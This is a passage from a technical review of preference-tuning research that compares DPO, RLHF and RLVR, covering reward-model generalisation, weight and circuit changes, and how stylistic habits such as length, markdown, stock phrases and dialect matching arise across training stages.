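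Suppose both distributions give 40% to "Sure" and 40% to "Certainly" and spread the rest thinly over other tokens. If the preferred response contains "Sure", the coefficient is about 0.52 for another "Sure" and −0.48 for "Certainly". When the hidden states are similar, a step that raises the reward of "Sure" lowers the reward of "Certainly" by almost as much, even though the two words mean the same here.

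Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four responses that agreed over four that disagreed, and both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, averaged over four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement in almost all cases when the responses were reworded.

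Real preference data give a less extreme result. The table shows average ranking accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on UltraFeedback face reworded tests made of paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and their new subjects are mathematics and code. Models trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, face a different set of mathematics pairs as the reworded test, and their new subjects are general chat and code.

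| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better on new wording, but after training on UltraFeedback, implicit reward models scored ten points higher on new subjects. Dependence on particular tokens therefore explains only part of the difference between them.

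Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts another proposed explanation, that implicit models have the harder job because they must learn to do both. The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, yet they could not generate a single correct cycle.

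These experiments compare how well reward models rank responses. They don't measure what DPO and RLHF do to a language model's hidden states. RLHF also changes token probabilities, so reinforcing "Sure" can lower the probability of "Certainly". But when the model writes "Certainly" during RLHF, the reward model scores the response, and training can correct an unwarranted drop. DPO on a fixed dataset can't correct it unless some pair contains that wording.

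### Reward models have stylistic biases too

A reward computed from hidden states can reflect layout and length as well as meaning, because hidden states encode all three. If most of the preferred responses contain lists, the difference $h_w-h_l$ will tend to point partly in a direction associated with lists. Every response with a list may then gain reward, whatever its words or language. An explicit reward model's ability to generalise across wordings helps it recognise a paraphrase, but could also spread a stylistic bias more widely.

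*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models overvalue bullet points and jargon, and RLHF can amplify biases like these. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model can learn to write longer answers than any in the preference data.

More training can reduce these biases. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. With more data, models of every size got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers that contained errors or missed the question. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones.

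On tests of subjective human or AI preferences, however, neither more data nor a larger model consistently helped. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests. As training scaled up, the reward models became more neutral about style, but some tests still favoured longer or richer answers, so a less biased reward model can score lower on them.

A more neutral model can still be biased, and the source of the data may matter as much as the scale. Votes on Stack Exchange come from people who often want a correct solution to a specific problem, whereas a judge of chatbot answers may have no such problem. Wang and colleagues also train their model further on ordinary preference datasets, which could teach it to favour length again.

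### How many weights does each method change?

The methods do not clearly differ in how many weights they change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after each training stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. The table also includes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt, and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

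| Method | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 86.5% |
| PPO | Mistral-7B, trained on mathematics | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |

SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO is therefore much closer to PPO than to SFT, though the models and data differ from row to row.

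The number of weights that change may depend on the data rather than the loss. DPO changed few weights when developers had first run SFT on similar data, so that the preference pairs resembled what the model would already write. Without that step, DPO left less than 8% of weights unchanged, as SFT usually does. But SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% unchanged. The KL penalty made little difference in a GRPO run, which left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

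The methods also tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model with DPO and compared the result with a version trained with PRIME, an online reinforcement learning method. PRIME had changed 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

These percentages partly reflect rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A change of less than half that amount disappears when the weight is rounded, so a low learning rate can leave many weights apparently untouched. Nor does a small number of changed weights imply a simple change. In the Tülu 3 8B DPO model, the average weight change had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so it was not confined to a few directions. (A matrix with nonzero entries only on its diagonal is mostly zeros, but it can still have full rank.)

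### Comparing circuits

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, report a clearer difference between DPO and online reinforcement learning. They examined the connections through which each attention step or block of neurons affects later ones. A block adds its output $O$ to the residual stream, from which a later block receives the hidden state $H$. To estimate how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change without that connection, they computed

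$$I(O,H)=-\langle\nabla_H\mathcal{L},\;O\rangle$$

This is a linear approximation, which avoids removing each connection in turn. The loss measures how well a model predicts the tokens of its own answer.

They applied the method to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair being an SFT model and a version of it with further training. They used only mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved with answers of similar length, and sampled 100 problems for each setting. The table gives results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, over roughly the first half of an average answer. Entropy measures how varied the connections' importance is, and high kurtosis means that a few connections are far more important than the rest.

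| Model | Further training | Average importance (×10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.76 → 6.52 | 0.137 → 0.323 | 402 → 249 |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Iterative DPO | 4.94 → 4.90 | 0.114 → 0.128 | 781 → 673 |

After PPO or GRPO, connections became more important on average and more varied (higher entropy), and fewer were extreme (lower kurtosis). Tests on a fourth pair, also trained with GRPO, ran out of memory at this length but showed the same pattern in shorter excerpts. DPO also reduced kurtosis in every test, but it had no consistent effect on average importance. After DPO, entropy rose on GSM8K problems but fell in most tests on College Math problems.

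DPO had a weaker effect even though its training run succeeded. The DPO model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 75.7% to 82.6%, a larger gain than the PPO model's rise from 29.1% to 32.6%.

However, the methods' training differed in almost every other way, including the starting model and the data. The PPO run used a reward model that scores individual steps of a mathematical solution, not one trained on people's preferences between responses, so it was not RLHF in the usual sense. With only one DPO model, the effect of DPO cannot be separated from that of Qwen2.5. The importance scores also depend on confidence, because the gradient shrinks as a model becomes more certain of its own tokens. A change in average importance could therefore reflect a change in confidence rather than a rearranged circuit.

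Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to fresh sampling, which exposes a model to many more solutions than a fixed dataset does. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning at two sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random). The average importance of connections rose more at 0.6 than at 1.0, and GSM8K accuracy was also higher, at 51.2% compared with 36.5%. Sampling therefore affects both the circuits and the results. But both runs used fresh sampling, so comparing them doesn't show that it explains the contrast with DPO. Variety alone can't be the explanation either, because the more varied samples produced the smaller change.

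### The closest matched comparison

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, come closest to a fair comparison of PPO and DPO. They applied these and four other methods to the same three instruction-tuned models, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families. Each method learned a small correction to the attention weights. The training data were different versions of UltraFeedback, so the preferences were closely related but not identical.

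One test measured how well a linear probe could tell preferred from rejected responses using the last token's hidden state. PPO left the probe's accuracy roughly unchanged, while DPO lowered it in the Llama and Qwen models. A second test used a crosscoder, a network that finds features shared by two models and gives each feature a direction in both. More of these directions rotated after DPO than after PPO, although most features remained shared.

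PPO may have disrupted the models' representations less than DPO simply because it had less effect overall. On MT-Bench, a test in which an AI judge scores answers out of ten, the Llama model scored 6.33 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.23 after PPO. The Qwen model's corresponding scores were 7.35, 7.39 and 7.37. Neither method changed the scores much, but two methods can produce similar scores while changing the text by quite different amounts.

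The probe result also doesn't measure whether a model learned the preferences, because neither method trains the language model to represent them in the last token's hidden state. DPO's implicit reward sums log-probabilities from every position, and PPO's reward comes from a separate network.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the contrast arises because DPO treats each pair as a separate classification problem, while PPO and SimPO improve the model iteratively. SimPO does not fit this explanation. It used the same fixed pairs as DPO and also raises preferred responses relative to rejected ones, yet it left the geometry largely intact, so fixed pairs alone can't account for DPO's effect. The results also varied between model families, and Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

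### RLVR is a different treatment

Much of the recent work on how reinforcement learning affects model internals, including the finding that effective rank falls, concerns RLVR. This work can't substitute for studies of RLHF, because the reward in RLVR doesn't come from a model of people's preferences. The published Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models were also trained with RLVR after DPO, so comparing their DPO and RLVR checkpoints shows the effect of adding a stage rather than replacing DPO.

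Gupta, Zhang and Jin (*Many Biases, One Circuit*, 2026) studied this additional stage. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is B, and measured how much each hint raised the probability of the wrong option. The effect grew from the DPO checkpoint to the final one in 12 of 13 comparisons. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where RLVR had barely changed the weights. In one model from each family, they also ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints of this kind, the swap moved the effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, so RLVR changed behaviour largely by changing where the model attends.

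A properly matched experiment is feasible. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used the same data to train two Qwen base models separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. Using crosscoders, they found that SFT quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the features less and more gradually. They did not test DPO or RLHF with a reward model.

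## How is style tracked across training, and when does it move?

Researchers track style by counting the same stylistic features in each checkpoint's responses to a fixed set of prompts, with sampling settings held constant. The results so far suggest that SFT introduces most of a model's recognisable habits and that DPO then strengthens some and weakens others. Nearly all of these results come from comparing the final checkpoints of successive training stages, so they show that style changed during DPO but not when.

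### Turning responses into numbers

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used an unusually broad set of measures. They started with 300 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, none of which included style instructions such as a request for bullet points. They sampled responses at temperature 1, discarded refusals, unfinished answers and junk, and kept a prompt only if every checkpoint still had at least 30 responses to it. That left 263 prompts for the comparison of training stages.

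Judging style from a single response per prompt can be misleading. Suppose a checkpoint opens its responses with "Sure" 45% of the time and "Here" 55% of the time. Always picking the most probable word would never produce "Sure". If training raised the probability of "Sure" to 55%, the same method would always produce it, making a modest shift look like a complete change.

Four of the study's 25 measures compare the content of two responses. The other 21 cover length, paragraphs, headers, lists, bold and italic text, punctuation, readability, emotional tone, how varied, common and concrete the words are, and the mix of grammatical categories. A separate language model judges whether a response opens with a stock phrase such as "Certainly!" and whether it closes with one such as "I hope this helps".

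Longer responses tend to contain more list items, bold phrases and punctuation marks, so the researchers count these per 100 words. They leave out code and tables when they measure vocabulary and grammar, because a model that added more code would otherwise appear to have changed its prose. They don't correct yes-or-no measures, such as whether a response uses headers, for length, so if DPO makes answers longer, some of the rise in headers may come from that alone.

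Suppose an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint that follows it each answer the same 100 prompts once. Headers appear in 12 of the SFT responses and 40 of the DPO responses, a rise of 28 percentage points. If the responses are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 16 to 40 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten responses to each of ten prompts instead, the interval should be wider, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Qiu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole prompts when they calculate intervals.

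A single rate doesn't suit a feature with several categories, such as punctuation. Here researchers can compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each lies from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Suppose commas, full stops and colons make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the punctuation in the SFT responses, and 40%, 30% and 30% in the DPO responses. The average of the two distributions is 45%, 35% and 20%. Their KL divergences from this average, using logarithms to base 2, are 0.053 and 0.041, so the distance is 0.047 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). We can't tell from this distance that colons became three times as common, or whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Splitting the SFT responses into two random halves and measuring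 the distance between them would give a baseline for chance variation.

Qiu and colleagues compare responses two at a time and average the results. This can give surprising values for yes-or-no features, where the distance is the share of pairs in which only one response has the feature. In the header example, if the rates are the same for every prompt, the distance is 42% for an SFT response paired with a DPO response, 21% for two SFT responses and 48% for two DPO responses. The DPO checkpoint seems less consistent only because its rate is closer to 50%. Such distances are hard to interpret without the rates.

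### Which measures match what readers notice?

To check the measures, Qiu and colleagues asked eight annotators to compare 90 pairs of responses, with three annotators for each pair. The annotators first rated overall similarity, then a day later rated similarity of meaning and of form separately. The table shows the rank correlations between selected measures and those ratings. Embedding similarity is the cosine between vectors that a separate model computes for whole texts, and researchers often use it as an all-purpose measure.

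| Measure | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| List use | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Header use | 0.108 | 0.389 |
| Bold or italic use | 0.197 | 0.270 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| Stock opening | 0.031 | −0.007 |

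Embedding similarity correlated only weakly with form (0.140, not statistically significant). In one pair, both responses explained what a linear graph is, one at length with headers and mathematical notation and the other briefly. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but annotators rated their similarity 1 out of 5 for form and 3 out of 5 for meaning. An embedding model trained on writing style had a higher correlation with form, 0.509, though a single score can't show which feature changed.

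The study may overstate the importance of lists and headers, because the researchers edited some responses to vary them. They also varied openings and closings, but annotators gave these almost no weight. A measure with a low correlation can still be useful, because someone who reads "Certainly!" fifty times a week probably cares about it, even if someone comparing two responses may not.

### Base models copy the formatting of their examples

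Researchers often show a base model a few example questions and answers before the real question. The model tends to copy the format of those answers, whether they use bold labels and lists or plain text, so its apparent style comes partly from the examples. Comparing it with an SFT model that received no examples could make SFT seem to add or remove formatting when the difference came only from the prompt.

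Qiu and colleagues tested three examples with their formatting intact and the same three without it. With plain examples, they had to discard 24% of the responses from the Olmo 3 base model and 18% of those from Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3. With formatted examples, they discarded 9% from each. The choice of examples therefore affected which responses were left to measure as well as how they looked. The researchers treat the base models only as a rough reference and draw their conclusions from SFT onwards, where every checkpoint received the same kind of prompt.

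### Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 from SFT to RLVR

The stage comparison measures how Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B differ after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Many of the differences in layout, vocabulary, openings and closings were already pronounced after SFT. DPO then brought the content of the two models' responses closer together. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine-tenths of the fall came during DPO. Sentence-by-sentence matching and overlap in wording also increased.

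By the end of RLVR, the two models differed more in their use of headers, openings and closings than after SFT, but less in how densely they used lists. The difference in vocabulary diversity grew during DPO and shrank during RLVR.

These figures measure the gap between two models, not how much either one changed. If DPO made both models write 200 words more, the gap in length would stay the same. If both went from using headers in a tenth of their responses to half, the share of mismatched pairs would rise from 18% to 50%, even though both had changed in the same way. The Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so their convergence in content may not extend to models from different developers.

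Openings and closings also distinguish finished models from one another. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means two models' responses differ no more than responses from a single model, and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, but openings scored 0.115 and closings 0.101. Between 2024 and 2026, models from five families became more alike in their use of lists and less alike in their closings. Those releases differ in size, architecture and data, so the trend can't be attributed to DPO.

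### Replying in the user's variety of English

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, examined whether language models at each training stage adapt their language to the user, as people often do. They studied ten lineages, each consisting of a base model and the checkpoints built from it. They used 287 requests, each in Standard American English and several other varieties with the same content. In one African American English (AAE) version, for example, the user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies".

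The researchers counted features of each variety in the replies, leaving out phrases copied from the request. A convergence score of 1 means the replies to two versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ. In OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. It was 0.060 after RLVR. The score for AAE was 0.022 in the base model and near zero after SFT, so DPO could hardly lower it further.

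The base model's score can depend heavily on how it is prompted. For informal English, the OLMo-2-7B base model scored 0.413 with a chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns, but the paper's main table lists 0.023 for the same model, presumably with a different prompt format. With the chat template held fixed, DPO lowered convergence to informal English in all ten lineages.

The models could still write AAE. Training had changed their default style far more than the range of styles they could produce. When asked to use the user's variety, the OLMo-2-7B DPO model produced AAE features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% in its ordinary replies.

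When a model replies to everyone in Standard English, its replies can't show whether training treated those users alike. Kou and colleagues therefore also measured how each stage changed the probability of replies they had prepared. Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the change in a reply's log-probability per token since the previous stage. With $v$ for the user's variety and $s$ for Standard English, the matching bonus is

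$$\mathrm{MB}=\big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_s)\big]-\big[\hat r(x_s,y_v)-\hat r(x_s,y_s)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how far training favoured the reply in the variety when the user also wrote in it, and the second measures the same thing when the user wrote in Standard English. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general shift for or against the variety, so a negative bonus means that training disfavoured matching the user.

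The DPO update had a negative bonus for AAE in nine of the ten lineages. In OLMo-2-7B, the bonus was −0.018 per token. Over a 100-token reply, this adds up to −1.8 and cuts the relative odds of the AAE reply to about a sixth of what they would be if the update had the same effect for both users. The bonus for British spelling was not detectably negative in nine lineages.

The exception for AAE was OLMo-2-32B, where DPO raised the probability of replies that were unlikely under the SFT model much more than in any other lineage. After adjusting for the replies' initial probability and length, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singapore English in all ten lineages. They devised this test after registering their analysis plan. The planned analysis gave results in the same direction in nine lineages, but they were statistically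 clear in only two.

DPO isn't solely responsible for the pattern, since SFT also had a negative AAE bonus in all four lineages for which the paper lists it. The comparison with British English is imperfect because the British features are spellings, while many of the AAE features are grammatical. Training may treat spelling and grammar differently regardless of social status.

The effect of DPO also depends on its data. Kou and colleagues retrained OLMo-2-1B with added pairs in which the preferred reply used African American English or Singapore English. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on features outside the added data. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the total, convergence on those features rose in all four runs, by 0.043 on average, but the models also began using dialect features in replies to Standard English messages. A more balanced set of pairs, which also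 penalised excessive or unwanted dialect, raised convergence by 0.173 without detectably increasing dialect use in replies to Standard English.

### A Mandarin phrase across 12 checkpoints

In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese readers often associate with AI writing. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five model families. The table shows how uses per 10,000 characters changed between each pair of checkpoints, based only on prompts that both had answered.

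| Model family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | – |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | – |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | – |

The phrase became more common at every stage shown, and in both families with a DPO checkpoint the larger rise came during DPO. But the increases are small. If 1,000 answers averaged 1,000 characters each, a rise of 0.154 would mean about 15 more uses in total. Leaving out unfinished answers also turns the rise from base to SFT in OLMo 2 into a fall.

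The two DPO results are not independent either, because the preference datasets for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 share more than 260,000 prompts, nearly all of Tülu 3's. In both datasets, the preferred answers contain the phrase slightly more often than the rejected ones.

The human reference texts used the phrase 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it less than about half as often, while five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often. DPO as applied to these open models therefore doesn't by itself explain why the commercial models use the phrase more often than the human texts.

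Frequency alone can't show whether the phrase is a tic, because "not X, but Y" is also a normal way to correct a misconception. Peng and colleagues classified 307 uses by the commercial models according to whether the context gave a reason to reject X and whether rejecting it added anything. They judged 52.8% to be correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on such labels. The researchers didn't classify uses by the open checkpoints, so it is unclear whether DPO added unnecessary uses, justified ones or both.

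### Habits that only certain prompts trigger

Averages over general prompts can miss a habit that appears only in particular contexts. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in Tülu 3. Its SFT data combine many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, but a model can also learn accidental patterns from them. For example, 85% of the uses of "elucidate" in this data come from one coding dataset, and the model sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses similarly formal vocabulary.

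Another accidental habit was to end answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contained this pattern. Models that Murray and colleagues trained on data without the phrase never produced it in the tests, and models used it more often as its share of the data rose. This is unusually direct evidence that SFT introduced the habit.

To follow habits through later stages, the researchers added the suspected trigger to a set of prompts and measured how much more often the habit appeared. They reported three examples across the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B:

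- very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- Python code with no introductory sentence after the exact words "Write a Python function"
- a particular kind of mathematical solution after a long and elaborate framing of the problem

DPO and RLVR sometimes strengthened these habits and sometimes weakened them, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which. The habits generally persisted, possibly because the preference pairs have little to do with most of them. For example, a pair about holiday plans gives no direct information about how long an answer in Malay should be, but training on it changes weights that the model also uses for Malay.

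Such habits can also make answers less accurate. Tülu 3's training data include tasks with section labels like "Context:" that call for very short answers. When Murray and colleagues reformatted logic questions in that style, the finished Tülu 3 model used 70% fewer tokens, often left out its working and lost 14% in accuracy. A comparison model without this training hardly changed.

### Does DPO make responses less varied?

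Training can also change how much a model's style varies between responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured this in Olmo 3 by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and averaging the embedding distance between them. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
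|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. It removed 37% of what Instruct had left after SFT, but only about 11% of what Think had left. The study attributes this to Think having little left to lose, but that can't fully explain the gap in percentages. The preference data also differed. Instruct's SFT stage had restored some of the diversity that Think's had removed, so DPO may have removed variety that Instruct had only recently regained.

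Embeddings mostly reflect meaning, so this is mainly a loss of variety in content. Variety in wording often held steady or increased. In creative writing, Think's embedding diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

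The same three researchers found a larger effect of DPO in an earlier study. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested how well the skill carried over to news articles. DPO nearly halved embedding diversity, from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24, whereas in Olmo 3 Think almost all of the loss came during SFT. The effect of DPO on diversity evidently depends on the starting model and the data.

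Diversity fell most with synthetic data. For one set of models, the researchers used a larger "teacher" model's summaries of news articles as the preferred responses and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. Diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 with DPO and the other methods that train on fixed data. About 10% of the trained models' summaries began with "The article discusses" and continued with what "the author" argues or describes, even when the articles were unrelated. This was close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%, whereas only about 0.2% of human summaries followed the template.

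The template can't be attributed to DPO alone, because SFT also used the teacher's summaries. Models trained with PPO and GRPO on the teacher's preferences kept more diversity, at 0.22 and 0.25, perhaps because they learned partly from their own responses. An AI judge preferred the repetitive DPO model's news summaries to the human reference 78.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the DPO model trained only on Reddit data. The judge saw one article at a time, so it couldn't detect repetition across summaries.

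### Comparing stages is not the same as tracking steps

Comparing a model after SFT with the same model after DPO shows only the net change in style. If 12% of responses have headers after SFT and 40% after DPO, the rate may have climbed steadily, jumped in the first hundred steps, or reached 60% before falling back. Stopping DPO early would limit a steady rise, but it would do little about an early jump, and it could leave the rate above 40% if training stopped near the peak.

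Step-by-step records of DPO training mostly cover quantities other than style, such as the probabilities of prepared texts and effective rank. The study of subspace overlap tracked one stylistic behaviour, repetition, but repetition hardly changed in its DPO runs from the base model.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute once the checkpoints exist. Researchers could save a checkpoint every few dozen steps of a DPO run, have each one answer the same prompts, and plot the style measures against the training step, the margin and the KL divergence from the reference model. A matching SFT run on only the preferred responses would show whether headers become common just as fast without the rejected responses.

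## Which stylistic habits does DPO amplify, and can they be corrected?

Two stylistic preferences that are equally strong in the training data can have very different effects on what the model writes. Attempts to correct particular habits help explain why, because a correction that works or creates a new problem is evidence about what caused the habit.

### Equal preferences, unequal effects

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured annotators' preferences for length and for markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. They used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 pairs of responses. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators preferred the longer one 73% of the time. When only one response contained markdown, they preferred that response almost exactly as often. The log-odds (the logarithm of wins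 divided by losses) were 0.99 for length and 0.98 for markdown.

In experiments with three random seeds per model, DPO lengthened Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's responses by 96 tokens on average, from 289 to 385, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 68. The share of responses with markdown hardly changed, rising from 58.3% to 61.8% for Qwen and from 56.0% to 56.7% for Llama. Both changes were within the uncertainty across seeds.

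Both models had nevertheless learned to favour markdown. On new pairs, their implicit rewards agreed with the annotators about 7 percentage points more often when only one response contained markdown than when both or neither did. Correcting for the markdown preference closed this gap in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because such pairs are easier to judge. DPO can therefore teach a model to recognise a favoured style without making it write that way more often.

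### Why did length grow and not markdown?

Ferrara and colleagues report this contrast but don't test its cause. One likely reason is that large differences in length were much more common than differences in markdown, occurring in 58.7% and 26.4% of judgments respectively, by the study's definitions. Per 100 judgments, the longer response therefore won about 43 times and lost 16, a surplus of 27 wins, while the response with markdown won about 19 times and lost 7, a surplus of 12.

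Another experiment in the paper suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers signed UltraFeedback responses with first names typical of women or men and of black or white people, then simulated annotators who favoured some names over others. Names typical of women had a surplus of about 12 wins per 100 judgments, the same as markdown. Yet DPO raised the smaller model's probability of signing with such a name from 0.50 to 0.96.

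How the two responses in a pair differ probably matters too. A fifth of the pairs in this experiment contained the same response signed with two different names. Shared text cancels in the gradient, so these pairs train the model only on the signature. Markdown depends on choices throughout a response, and real responses that differ in markdown usually differ in many other ways.

The signatures also show how a moderate bias can become a near-universal habit. DPO fits the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, to the annotators' preferences. Suppose two responses differ in only one feature, and annotators favour it with log-odds of 1. DPO's best solution then raises the feature's log-odds in the model's writing by $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ the increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The smaller model fell far short of this limit, since going from 0.50 to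 0.96 multiplies the odds by only about 24. The strength of a habit may therefore depend largely on how far the model moves towards the limit before training stops.

The study may also miss some growth in markdown. Its measure counts a response with one bold phrase the same as one made entirely of lists. The researchers also adjusted the markdown rate for length, which removes any increase that came with longer responses.

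### Which internal features does preference tuning use?

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for stylistic preferences inside the model. These networks re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as code syntax or flattery.

The researchers froze two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter at one layer of each. For every hidden state $x$, the adapter produces a list $v$ of features to strengthen or weaken. The autoencoder's decoder $D$ turns that list into a vector, which changes the hidden state:

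$$x' = x + D(v)$$

Nothing else in the model can change, so whatever the adapter learns from the preference data has to appear in $v$. Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model, and added a penalty that kept the number of adjusted features small.

An automated classifier then used written descriptions of the features to pick out two groups. "Style" features concern things such as markdown, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" features concern ethics, safety and honesty. The adapter raised the share of active features that were stylistic by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and lowered the share that were alignment features by 44% and 54% respectively. The researchers switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group at a time and measured the training loss, where lower is better, to find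 out which changes helped satisfy the preferences.

| Adjustments switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style adjustments undid about 58% of the improvement in the loss, while switching off the alignment adjustments undid about 1%. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. The average style feature mattered about 37 times as much as the average alignment feature in the 2B model, and almost 6 times as much in the 9B model.

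This comparison sets style against only part of what counts as substance. A feature for arithmetic or French history could help a model recognise a correct answer, but it would belong to neither group. In the 9B model, switching off both groups undid only 45% of the improvement, so other features also contributed substantially.

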